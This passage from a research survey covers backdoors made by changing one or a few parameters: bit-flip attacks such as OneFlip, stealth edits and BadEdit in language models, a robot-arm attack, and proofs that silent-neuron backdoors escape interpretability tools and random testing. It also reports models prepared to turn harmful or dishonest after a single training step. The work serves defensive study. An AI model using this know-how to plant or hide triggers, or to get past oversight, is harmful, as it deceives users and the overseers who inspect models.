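*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) shows that quantized models are vulnerable too. Its attack, SOLEFLIP, also identifies a promising weight and flips one of its bits. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the average success rate was 98.9 percent and the average loss of clean accuracy was 0.0 percent. The networks again included a vision transformer. One-parameter backdoors therefore do not depend on floating-point arithmetic, although both attacks come from the same research group.

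Quantized models also contain numbers that affect more of the computation than any single weight. A group of integer weights shares a *scale factor*, and each integer is multiplied by it to get the value the network uses. With a factor of 0.01, the integers 10, −4 and 25 become 0.1, −0.04 and 0.25. Doubling the factor doubles all three values. In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use these factors to attack vision transformers. Their attack flips more than one bit, but it shows why counting the changed numbers in a file can understate how much of the computation has changed.

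### How much the trigger does by itself

Nearly all of the effect comes from combining the bit flip with the trigger. Li and colleagues also tried their triggers on the unedited networks, and the results (last column of the table) were close to chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes and 0.1 percent with a thousand. The flip without the trigger also had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, for example, the edited network put 10.24 percent of ordinary images into the target class.

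But that comparison uses a trigger designed for the edited network. An attacker who couldn't change the weights would design a different pattern, optimised to push as many images as possible into the target class. Li and colleagues tested one such method with the same 1,024 images. Its patterns succeeded on 28.5 percent of the traffic signs, 34.4 percent of CIFAR-100 images, 44.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 56.3 percent of ImageNet images. Against this stricter baseline, flipping one bit raises the attacker's success rate by between 43 and 71 percentage points.

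The gain from flipping bits also depends on how large the trigger may be. *ROBBIN* uses a 10 by 10 pixel patch on 32 by 32 images, which covers about a tenth of the picture, as TBT's did. When a defence stopped the flips on one memory module, the patch alone still fooled the full-precision ResNet-20 on 49 percent of images and the 8-bit version on 62 percent. With the flips, the success rates were 90 and 95 percent, so the flips added only 41 and 33 points.

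The attacker has little control over what a OneFlip trigger looks like. An optimisation finds the pattern for the chosen neuron, and the attacker can only trade its visibility against its strength. Penalising visibility more heavily makes the pattern nearly invisible but also lowers the neuron's activation, which leaves fewer usable weights. The experiments also add the pattern to the image digitally, whereas Gu and his co-authors could use a real Post-it because they had trained their network to recognise one.

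An attacker who can edit more weights has more freedom in choosing the trigger. Hong and colleagues used preset squares, checkerboards and watermarks, although the network's existing behaviour still limited their choice. Their face-recognition network ignored the corners of photographs, where no recognisable part of a face had ever appeared, so they used only the watermark for that network. Li and colleagues do not fix the trigger in advance because it may fail to activate the right neuron. They suggest that an attacker could combine OneFlip with inconspicuous trigger designs from other work, but those designs may fail for the same reason.

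### The defences in the experiments

Li and colleagues describe OneFlip as resilient to backdoor defences. They discuss three kinds (detecting backdoored models, retraining them, and filtering out triggered inputs) but tested OneFlip only against retraining.

They trained each network for another five passes through its original training data, then let the attacker reuse his old triggers and try several different bits of each weight. The average success rate over all pairs of weight and trigger dropped to 13.3 percent on CIFAR-10, 5.2 percent on GTSRB, 1.4 percent on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 percent on ImageNet. The best pair in each network still succeeded on about 99 percent of images or more. Retraining therefore doesn't remove the weakness, but most of the attacker's old pairs stop working, and he would have to find one that still works without knowing the new weights.

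Li and colleagues argue that OneFlip avoids detection tools such as Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, because these tools usually examine a model before it goes into service and OneFlip changes it afterwards. They accept that someone could repeat the examination later, or check that the stored weights haven't changed, but note that such checks run only periodically and take up computing time. Rakin, He and Fan had made the same argument for TBT. The argument leaves open what a detector would find if someone ran it on the edited network, which is the question that matters for interpretability. Li and colleagues concede that input filtering may pose a challenge, because the attacker has to send the trigger through the model.

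The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* provides some evidence on whether SOLEFLIP backdoors can be detected. It shows patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from backdoored models, for the target class and five other classes in each set of images. The pattern for the target class looks much like the others, but this is a comparison by eye, whereas Neural Cleanse normally uses a numerical test for unusually small patterns. It would also be unsurprising for trigger search to fail if these networks resemble the ones Li and colleagues tested, where patterns that work on many images exist without any backdoor.

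None of the OneFlip experiments used an interpretability tool. Nobody examined the edited network's activations or checked its last-layer weights for outliers, even though the attack leaves a weight above 1 in a layer where most are smaller. A follow-up, *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), tests its own attack against a wider range of defences. The four it uses include Neural Cleanse; Activation Clustering, which looks for separate groups in a network's activations; and ABS, which artificially stimulates neurons and monitors the output. But its attack disturbs the hardware while the network is computing and doesn't change the weights in memory, so its results don't establish how well these defences would work against OneFlip.

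### Reliability on real memory

To use OneFlip or TBT, an attacker needs to know the network's architecture and all its weights, have a small set of clean images, and be able to run a program on the machine that hosts the model. The attacker doesn't need the training data or any part in training. OneFlip's calculations before the attack took about 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and three days for the ImageNet transformer on a powerful graphics processor. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their models confidential and getting onto the same physical machine may be difficult.

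The memory is another obstacle. Li and colleagues reproduced the flips on two machines and found that the same cells remained vulnerable after a restart. Their released code covers only the calculations, so readers can use it to check that changing one bit creates the backdoor, but not that an attacker could flip only that bit.

*ROBBIN* comes closest to an independent test of this last step. It ran OneFlip on memory modules from three manufacturers and counted the effects of every bit that flipped, including the unintended ones. With ResNet-20, OneFlip worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the second module, the success rate was 83.2 percent and clean accuracy fell from 90.2 to 77.7 percent. On the third, the success rate was 66.7 percent and clean accuracy fell to 64.2 percent. With VGG-16, a larger network, accuracy fell from 93.3 percent to between 52.5 and 75.2 percent,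 losses large enough for users to notice.

This comparison also calls for caution, because it promotes a competing attack and gave both methods a trigger of the same size in the same place, whereas OneFlip normally optimises its own. The intensity of the memory disturbance was also a choice, and a gentler one might have flipped fewer bits by accident. Even so, the results undermine the idea that OneFlip's reported success rate would hold on any machine. The competing attack plans for the unintended flips and reached about 90 percent success on all three modules. In the 8-bit version of ResNet-20 this took 70 to 86 flips, so the more reliable attack on real memory again involved changing dozens of bits.

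These difficulties concern how the change gets into memory, and don't affect the finding that the right change to one weight creates a backdoor. A supplier like the one Hong and colleagues imagine could write the new value straight into the model file, without unintended flips or access to the user's machine. The supplier could just as easily change thousands of weights and choose the trigger, and so would have reason to change just one only if a smaller change were harder to detect.

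## Single-parameter changes in language models

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so a OneFlip backdoor only has to raise one class score when the trigger is present. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands, and an attacker may need to control hundreds of these choices. Changing a single weight or neuron can drastically affect a language model, but most known cases damage the model or remove a safeguard on every input, so they are not backdoors.

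### Changes that act on every input

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model began to write gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. When they set 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero, some of them larger than this one, accuracy fell by less than a point. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a *super weight*, and found between one and six in each model they list.

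Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, which it passes to the next layer. A super weight sits in an early layer and multiplies an activation that is already unusually large. The enormous product stays in the list through all the later layers, with the same position and size for every prompt. Among other effects, it lowers the scores of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4 percent probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent.

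Because a super weight multiplies something large on every prompt, changing it disturbs every reply, which makes it unsuitable for a backdoor.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the relevant layers, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues look for a spike in the activations. The second group of models may therefore have super weights that they missed.

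The same experiments suggest that a weight whose removal badly damages a model can be a poor place to train in new behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy on four-option science questions dropped from 60.7 percent to about 25 percent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent, though they ran this comparison only once. They contrast their failure with the method of Morris and colleagues, which trains only 13 numbers but changes whole layers at once.

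An attacker who can flip only one bit can also ruin a language model. *SBFA* (2025) reports single flips that push Qwen, Llama and Gemma models below chance on standard tests, even though the changed weight stays within the normal range for its layer. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes catastrophic failures from one flipped bit in a model's weight file. As with image classifiers, random flips are much less dangerous. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that flipped random bits in a small language model at a rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 2,400 flips per million 8-bit weights. Only 26 of those trials ended in severe failure.

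The damage from flipping a chosen bit depends on the model and on how the bit is chosen. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of choosing bits on three models, flipping 64 bits per method in each model, one at a time. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips at least halved Mistral-7B's accuracy on exam questions. Only one did so in Llama-2-7B, and none reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by even a tenth. A simple method from *Maximal Brain Damage*, which needs no data, was the least effective. Across the three models, 191 of its 192 flips reduced accuracy by less than a tenth.

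Some bit flips in Llama-2-7B had an effect closer to what an attacker planting a backdoor would want. Among 64 bits chosen by another method, flipping any one of 18 made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the multiple-choice questions. At least 14 of these flips reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. The test used only the first token of each reply, so the model was working much like a classifier, and flipping one bit raised the score of one class. The effect did not depend on a trigger, however, so anyone who looked at the distribution of answers could notice it.

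Single neurons can also control whether a language model refuses harmful requests. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found this in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*. They changed an activation while the model was running, left the stored weights unchanged, and needed no trigger.

### Edits that respond to a trigger

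The smallest known edits that make a language model give a chosen reply to a chosen input replace a whole neuron. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) overwrite one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The new incoming weights make the neuron respond when the list of numbers the model updates from layer to layer closely matches the one produced by the attacker's prompt. The new outgoing weights push the model towards the attacker's reply. In Llama 3 8B, each set has 4,096 weights, so the edit changes 8,192 of about 8 billion. The edit is a rank-one change to each of two weight matrices.

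The neuron is useful because it has a threshold. A simple rank-one edit changes the output in proportion to how strongly the input matches the trigger, and ordinary inputs seldom have a match of exactly zero. If a prompt containing the trigger has a match of 10 and an ordinary prompt has a match of 0.3, the ordinary prompt receives 3 percent of the change. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 turns these values into 9 and 0, so the ordinary prompt is unaffected. Sutton and colleagues criticise earlier rank-one editing methods for leaking some of the change into every input.

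They also prove a limit on accidental activation. If test prompts come at random from some distribution, the chance that one of them sets off the edit is at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2),

where n measures how spread out the model's internal lists are for such prompts. For points spread evenly through a ball, n equals the number of dimensions. With n = 19 the limit is about one in a thousand, and with n = 39 about one in a million. In experiments with three language models, almost no other prompts in the test sets activated the new neuron when it was in a middle or late layer. The limit applies to random prompts and offers no protection against someone who searches for the trigger.

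Such an edit is a narrow backdoor because its trigger is one complete prompt. The attacker can disguise the trigger with particular typing errors or an unrelated opening sentence, but he can't add it to a text someone else chose. Li and colleagues' objection to the one-image attack could apply here too, though it is weaker when the attacker can type the prompt himself.

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) created a backdoor that works more like the yellow square on the stop sign. Its trigger is a rare string such as "tq", which can appear anywhere in the text. In GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the trigger made the model label film reviews as negative 100 percent of the time, up from 0 percent before the edit. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger stayed at 57.8 percent.

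The method needs only 15 examples, but it rewrites one matrix in each of three layers. These matrices hold about 31 million parameters in GPT2-XL and 200 million in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, or 2 to 3 percent of each model. The edit is simple for its size because it has low rank. By the method's formula, an example and its clean counterpart each add at most 1 to the rank, so with 15 pairs the edit to each matrix has a rank of at most 30.

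*BadEdit* needs several examples because the list of numbers that represents its trigger, "tq", inside the model changes with the surrounding text. A rank-one edit can attach a new answer to a phrase such as "the CEO of Apple" because that phrase's representation is fairly stable, but no single list can represent "tq" in every sentence.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack with the fewest changes in a related system. It targets models that take camera images and written instructions and produce the movements of a robot arm. The trigger is an object, a red mug in one set of experiments, and the attack is meant to make the robot fail at its task when the object is in view. It flips 68 bits. Sixty of the flips change one neuron, which has 8,705 parameters in one of the models, so that it responds to the trigger object and stays negative on everything else. The other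 eight all change a single weight in the next layer, so that the neuron's response is large enough to ruin the movement.

Across two models and four sets of tasks, the attack success rate was between 90 and 100 percent, and the robots' success rate without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the red-mug experiments, the robot never completed its task with the red mug in view but succeeded about 96 percent of the time with a green one. With an orange mug, its success rate was between 65 and 83 percent.

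| Work | Trigger | Parameters changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | an object in view | at most 61 | the robot fails |
| Sutton and colleagues | one complete prompt | 8,192 in Llama 3 8B | a chosen reply |
| *BadEdit* | a rare word in any text | 31 million in GPT2-XL, 200 million in GPT-J | a chosen label, fact or tone |

The counts come from different methods and aren't the minimum needed for each effect. In the robot models, though, changing one weight is enough to cause the failure once a suitable detector exists, and nearly all the flips are used to build that detector. OneFlip avoids this step by using an existing neuron as the detector and designing the trigger to activate it.

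### Models that misbehave after one gradient step

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, studied a different kind of small change, a single further training step on harmless data. They trained language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, to pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After that step, the models answered harmful requests, revealed data they were supposed to have forgotten, and gave false answers, but they remained useful for other purposes. The effect held for various step sizes and persisted through hundreds of further steps.

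A training step subtracts from each parameter its gradient multiplied by a step size α:

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the training loss and the gradient states how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises. Two networks can compute the same function and still have different gradients. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers, whose output is w₂ · w₁ · x. One version has both weights equal to 1, and another has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. They give identical outputs for every x, so no test of their behaviour can distinguish them.

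Suppose x is 1, the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, and α is 0.01. In the first version, both gradients are 1, so both weights fall to 0.99 and the output falls from 1 to about 0.98. In the second, the gradient for w₁ is 10 because w₂ multiplies any change in w₁. The step therefore takes w₁ from 0.1 to 0, and the output falls to 0.

The proof by Bakman and colleagues uses the same freedom with matrices to replace two adjacent layers W₂W₁ with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁). This leaves the function unchanged, but A is chosen so that one update step on the given data produces a forbidden answer. They conclude that no amount of testing a model's answers can certify how it will behave after an update. In a second theorem, they show that a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers, where h is the width of the hidden layer, or 4,095 answers for a width of 4,096.

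A gradient step, like the edits of Garg and colleagues, can be small in magnitude but changes many parameters at once, so the result doesn't show that changing one parameter is enough.

The attacker also has to prepare the model beforehand, as with the dormant backdoors of Fu and colleagues. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other work in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. This differs from a secret word because the user supplies the trigger unknowingly, and the model then misbehaves for everyone.

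Ordinary models can also lose their safeguards during further training. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on a few harmless examples can be enough. The effect of the preparation is therefore the difference between a prepared and an unprepared model after the same step.

### Why one weight is harder to use in a language model

No published work appears to demonstrate a triggered backdoor made by changing one scalar weight in a language model, although new attacks appear every month and an example could easily have been missed. This absence is only weak evidence that such a backdoor is impossible, because few researchers seem to have tried to make one. The way language models work suggests that it would be harder to make than in a classifier.

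The makers of Gaperon, a family of language models, planted a harmless backdoor in the models. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter version switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this backdoor and argues that any such behaviour involves detecting the trigger, carrying a signal through the middle layers and redirecting the output at the end.

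As in a classifier, the attacker needs an existing neuron that responds to the trigger and to little else. Sutton and colleagues point out that an attacker can't adjust text continuously, like the pixels of an image, because it consists of separate tokens. The attacker can still try different strings, but the search is harder and the resulting trigger may look strange. The same string also produces different activations in different sentences, as *BadEdit* found.

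OneFlip changes the last layer, so no later layers can disturb the effect. The effect of an edit to an earlier layer has to survive all the layers that follow, and its side effects pass through them too. If the edit is very early, it can't easily distinguish between similar prompts because the model has not yet separated them well. Very late edits leave little computation to turn the signal into a reply. In GPT2-XL, *BadEdit* worked poorly in the first ten and last five layers and best in the middle. Sutton and colleagues also had the most success about halfway through their models.

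In the last layer of a typical language model, each weight connects one entry of the model's hidden state to the score of one token. Raising that weight can favour a single token, much as it favours a class in a classifier, but a sentence needs different tokens at different positions. If an edit produced the right token 99 percent of the time, independently at each position, a 100-token reply would be entirely correct only 37 percent of the time. Long replies also make an edit harder to hide. An edit that disturbs one ordinary token in a thousand would affect about 39 percent of 500-token replies.

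These calculations assume that the attacker wants an exact text, which one weight could not contain if the text were long and unrelated to what the model knows. The attacker may instead want something the model can already do, such as writing in French or taking a hostile tone. Each token depends on those before it, so changing the start of a reply could be enough to make the model continue in the same manner. *BadEdit* gives some idea of how reliable a change of tone can be. In GPT2-XL, the trigger made the model respond negatively to a topic in 96.4 percent of cases, and in 82.5 percent after the edited model had further training on ordinary instructions. When the target was the single word "Hungarian", the rate was above 99 percent both before and after that training.

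Gaperon also provides evidence that triggers can reuse a model's existing components. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Across their models, three to six heads appeared on both lists, which is 0.18 to 0.43 of the distinct heads across the two lists.

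This makes a small edit more plausible, because the attacker wouldn't have to give the model the ability to write French. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the signal crosses the middle layers along directions that ordinary language processing does not use. The model learned that route during training, when all its parameters could change. An attacker who edits only one weight would have to find a route that already exists.

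Attacking a language model that answers with one token, such as a filter that returns "yes" or "no", avoids most of the difficulties that long replies pose. The model's last layer works like a classifier's, and the bit flips that made Llama-2-7B favour "A" show that changing one bit can shift such an answer. To turn such a flip into a backdoor, an attacker would still have to find a suitable neuron and text that activates it.

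## Why analysis on ordinary inputs can miss the change

The argument against interpretability assumes that the edit leaves the network's internals the same, or nearly the same, on every input the analyst studies. This can be proved for some edits, but it holds only approximately for others, including the one-bit attacks on image classifiers.

### A neuron that is silent on every reference input

Suppose a neuron computes

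h(x) = ReLU(p(x) − 5),

where p(x), its projection, is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs when the network processes x. An analyst has a set S of reference inputs, none of which has a projection above 3. The attacker's trigger has a projection of 8. The neuron feeds one neuron in the next layer through an outgoing weight of 0, and the attacker changes that weight to 4.

This edit changes no activation and no output on any input in S. The proof has three steps:

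1. The network computes h, and everything before it, without using the outgoing weight. These values are the same in both networks.
2. For every x in S, p(x) − 5 is at most −2, so h(x) = 0. The outgoing weight multiplies zero and contributes nothing, whether it is 0 or 4.
3. The next layer therefore has the same activations in both networks. All later layers start from the same numbers and use the same parameters, so their activations and the final outputs are the same too.

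On the trigger, h is 3, and the edit adds 12 to the next neuron's total.

A tool that uses only activations and outputs on S must produce the same result before and after the edit. If the tool is randomized, it is equally likely to flag the tampered network and the original. This applies to probes, sparse dictionary learning and lists of the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly. Adding inputs to S doesn't help if their projections are all below 5 too.

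The proof does not cover tools that intervene in the network. If the analyst sets h to 3 while the network processes an ordinary input, the next neuron's total rises by 12 in the tampered network and does not change in the original. Copying the neuron's activation from one reference input to another does not reveal the tampering, because it replaces 0 with 0. The gradient with respect to the input is also the same in both networks, because the neuron stays off when a reference input changes slightly. But the gradient of the next neuron's total with respect to h is the outgoing weight, so a tool that records this gradient is reading a weight. The proof does not cover tools that read weights, and hiding a backdoor from them requires a stronger method, such as the cryptographic constructions.

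The exact result also depends on ReLU. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which, as Sutton and colleagues note, are only close to zero for strongly negative totals. A reference input with a projection of 3 gives a total of −2, where GELU outputs about −0.05 and SiLU about −0.24. With an outgoing weight of 4, these outputs would shift the next neuron's total by about −0.18 and −0.95, respectively. An attacker who can also rewrite the incoming weights can push ordinary totals much further below zero, where the response is negligible, but this requires changing a whole neuron.

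### When the neuron is weakly active

In an edit like the OneFlip attack of Li and colleagues, the second step of the proof fails because the chosen neuron is weakly active on ordinary images. Their released example raises a last-layer weight by 1.6, so if the neuron's activation on a photograph is 0.1, the target class's score rises by 0.16. An increase this small only occasionally changes the model's answer. Clean accuracy falls by an average of 0.06 percentage points, a net loss of six correct answers in a test set of 10,000 images.

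The edited weight is in the last layer, so it changes only the scores for one class. The network computes every hidden activation before it uses that weight, so those activations stay the same. A tool that reads only hidden activations cannot distinguish the edited network from the original on any input, with or without the trigger.

If the analyst had recorded the original network's scores, she could subtract them from the new ones. Only one class's score would differ, and the difference would equal 1.6 times the activation of one neuron, which would identify the changed weight. But an analyst with such a record may well have a copy of the original network too, and then it is simpler to compare the stored weights.

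Without a record, she has only one set of scores and cannot recognize that a score is 0.16 too high. With more images she could measure the average score more precisely, but she still would not know what it should be. The share of images assigned to each class doesn't help either. On CIFAR-10, the target class's share was only 0.24 percentage points above the expected 10 percent, and in a random sample of 10,000 images it varies by about 0.3 percentage points by chance.

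### Attacks against a secret test set

The silent neuron worked because no reference input was near the trigger. An attacker who doesn't know the reference inputs can't check this, so he needs a reason to expect it. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proved that in a space with many dimensions, chance alone will usually keep the reference inputs away from the trigger.

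*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting in which a network's owner keeps a secret validation set, a list of inputs together with the outputs of the uncompromised network. The owner tests for tampering by checking that the network still reproduces those outputs. The attacker can alter the network but knows only an upper limit, M, on the size of the list.

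Let F(u) be the original network's score for some class on input u, and F_a(u) the score after the attack. An *ε–Δ stealth attack* succeeds if

|F_a(u) − F(u)| ≤ ε for every u in the validation set, and

|F_a(u′) − F(u′)| ≥ Δ for the trigger u′.

Here ε is the largest disturbance allowed on the owner's inputs, and Δ is the effect the attacker needs on the trigger. If the silent neuron above fed a class score directly, it would meet the definition with ε = 0 and Δ = 12. With ReLU, ε can always be 0, so even an owner with a perfect record of the original outputs would find no difference.

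The 2020 theorem treats each input as a point in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The attacker picks a random trigger point in the ball and adds a neuron whose weights point towards it. The neuron's threshold is slightly below the trigger's projection onto that direction. The attack fails if any validation point's projection also exceeds the threshold.

For any one validation point, the trigger positions that it would spoil fill a smaller ball, whose radius in the limiting case is at most half that of the original. Halving the radius in n dimensions divides the volume by 2ⁿ. The M validation points together can therefore spoil at most M · 2⁻ⁿ of the possible positions, and the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

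1 − M · 2⁻ⁿ.

The exact guarantee is 1 − M · (1/(2γ))ⁿ, where γ is below 1 and measures how close the validation points may come to the trigger's projection. The two formulas converge as γ approaches 1, but the neuron then needs larger weights to separate the trigger from points just below it.

Suppose the owner has a million validation inputs. In 20 dimensions, the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of only 4.6 percent, because a million is close to 2²⁰ (1,048,576). In 30 dimensions, the guarantee is 99.9 percent. In 50 dimensions, the chance of failure is below one in a billion, and the owner would need about 10¹⁵ inputs to bring the guarantee down to a few percent. The guaranteed success rates are minimums, so an attack in 20 dimensions may succeed much more often than 4.6 percent.

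The theorem holds for any M validation inputs in the ball, even if they are neither typical nor random, provided the owner chose them without knowing the trigger.

### Three theorems on one-neuron attacks

The 2020 theorem places the trigger directly in feature space (the activations entering the attacked part of the network). A real attacker has to supply an image or a text, and may not find one that produces exactly the desired features. The three 2021 theorems allow for this. In them, the attacker picks target features at random and then finds an input whose features are within a relative error α of the target.

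| Theorem | Where the trigger's features lie | Assumption about the validation inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in a random direction from the origin | their features are within a known distance R of the origin |
| 2 | in a random direction from those of a chosen input | their features are within a known distance R of that input's |
| 3 | near a chosen input's, differing in only a few directions | they are random draws from a distribution that is not too concentrated |

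The first theorem does not require a large dimension. If the trigger lies at the edge of the ball that contains the validation features, the neuron's threshold cuts off only a thin cap of the ball. As the cap shrinks, the chance that it contains a validation point approaches zero in any dimension. In exchange, the attacker needs larger weights and a more precise search for the trigger.

The second theorem gives the same probabilities for a trigger placed near an input the attacker chooses, so that the trigger can pass for a legitimate input. The third allows a less precise search because it also assumes that the data's probability is not too concentrated in any small region. Specifically, a ball of radius r may contain at most C(2r/R)ⁿ of the probability, for some constant C.

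Tyukin and colleagues compare the guarantees for 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation inputs and C = 100. With an error of 1 percent, the first theorem guarantees success in 95.6 percent of cases and the third in 99.9 percent. With an error of 10 percent, the first theorem's bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing, while the third guarantees 88.6 percent. If the trigger may differ from the chosen input in only five directions, the third theorem guarantees 56.5 percent at the same 10 percent error.

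For language models, Sutton and colleagues add a version of their limit on accidental activation that holds for any fixed test prompt if the attacker randomises the trigger.

### The one-neuron experiments

Tyukin and colleagues tried the attack on two image classifiers, either by adding a neuron or by overwriting an existing one. An owner could easily notice an added neuron because it changes the shape of the network. Overwriting keeps the shape the same, and they chose to overwrite a neuron with little influence on later layers.

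On handwritten digits, the added neuron worked in all 20 attempts, producing the intended class on the trigger and not activating on the 2,475 validation images. Overwriting worked in 17 of 20 attempts. Before the attack, the network gave 14 of the 20 trigger images the same class as the images they were built from, so in most cases the trigger alone did not change the class.

The added neuron was less successful on CIFAR-10 photographs. It worked in 13 of 20 attempts, and in the other seven some of the 1,000 validation images activated it. Each image had 128 features, but on average only about nine were non-zero, so a layer with many neurons can still give the attacker few usable dimensions. This difficulty is consistent with the simple formula, which gives no guarantee here because M · 2⁻ⁿ is about 2 when n = 9 and M = 1,000.

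The experiments do not confirm the probabilities in the theorems. On the digits, the attacker's errors ranged from 18 to 44 percent. Tyukin and colleagues calculate that in the first attempt, each validation image could have up to a 15.6 percent chance of spoiling the attack under the theorem, so there is no guarantee with seven or more images. Even with a perfectly precise trigger, the figure would be 0.049 percent per image, still too high to guarantee success with 2,475 images. The attacks succeeded well outside the range where the theorems guarantee success, and Tyukin and colleagues accept that their bounds may be too cautious.

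The results also concern a whole neuron rather than a single parameter. In the digit network, the overwritten neuron had 200 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights. An attacker who changes a single weight needs a neuron that is already silent on ordinary inputs and that some trigger can activate. The theorems do not show that trained networks contain such neurons.

The silent-neuron proof covers an added ReLU neuron, or a single changed weight leading out of a neuron that was already silent. It does not fully apply when the attacker overwrites an existing neuron, because that neuron may have been active on ordinary images, and replacing it removes its contribution. The network's activations and class scores can then shift while its answers stay the same.

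### Directions that clean data do not use

Ordinary data can leave part of a network undetermined, in which case training does not favor one setting of that part over another. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that a single poisoned training example can plant a backdoor. Its clearest case is a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, trained on data that are always zero in some direction. The dark corner pixel in the earlier toy example is one such direction.

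The model's list of weights can be written as f = g + c · u, where u is a unit vector along the unused direction and g is at right angles to u. Clean inputs have no component along u, so their scores depend only on g. Training minimises the errors on the examples plus a penalty on the squared length of f, which equals ‖g‖² + c². If the poisoned example lies entirely along u, its error depends only on c. Training therefore finds the same g as it would without the poisoned example, and the poisoned model gives every clean input the same score as the clean model does.

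Suppose clean training gives the weights 2, −1 and 0, where the third input is a pixel that is always dark in clean images. Adding one poisoned example, with a value of 2 in that pixel and 0 elsewhere, can change the weights to 2, −1 and 0.5. Scores on clean images stay the same, but setting the pixel to 20 adds 10 to the score. Because the unused direction is a single pixel, the two models differ in exactly one parameter, even though the attacker never edited the weights directly.

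Peinemann and colleagues checked the result by adding an input that was always zero to real datasets. On 100 random test samples, the clean and poisoned linear models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

Peinemann and colleagues prove a weaker result for deep ReLU networks. One poisoned example in a random direction can plant a backdoor if the layers are wide enough and some other conditions hold, but the network may behave differently on clean data. In their experiments, the poisoned models assigned every patched test input to the attacker's class, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy on the original task. The patches could be conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, the patch, measured as a vector of pixel values, had about four times the magnitude of the largest clean image. They did not study whether a defender could detect the poisoned example or the backdoor.

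### What random testing can establish

An analyst who has nothing to compare the network with can run it on many inputs and look for bad behaviour. If a fraction q of ordinary inputs cause a visible failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if n tests produce no failure, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, this limit is about three in a million.

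Now suppose that the trigger is five particular tokens in a fixed order, and that the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the analyst draws five tokens uniformly at random, the chance of hitting the trigger is

(1/100,000)⁵ = 10⁻²⁵.

A 50% chance of finding the trigger would require about 7 × 10²⁴ random draws, which would take about 220 million years at a billion draws per second. If the trigger works anywhere in a text of 1,000 random tokens, it could appear at almost a thousand positions in each text, but the probability that a text contains it is still only about 10⁻²².

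The 3/n limit remains correct in this example, since a failure rate of 10⁻²⁵ is below three in a million. If the failure were an accidental fault, hardly anyone would ever encounter it. But an attacker can trigger it every time by typing the five tokens, so the failure rate on ordinary inputs is of little use for estimating the harm an attacker can do.

### Could the silence give the neuron away?

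A neuron that never fires on a million ordinary inputs is suspicious because a change could be hidden there. But the neuron is equally silent in the original network and the tampered one, so an analyst can't tell from its silence whether anyone has made a change.

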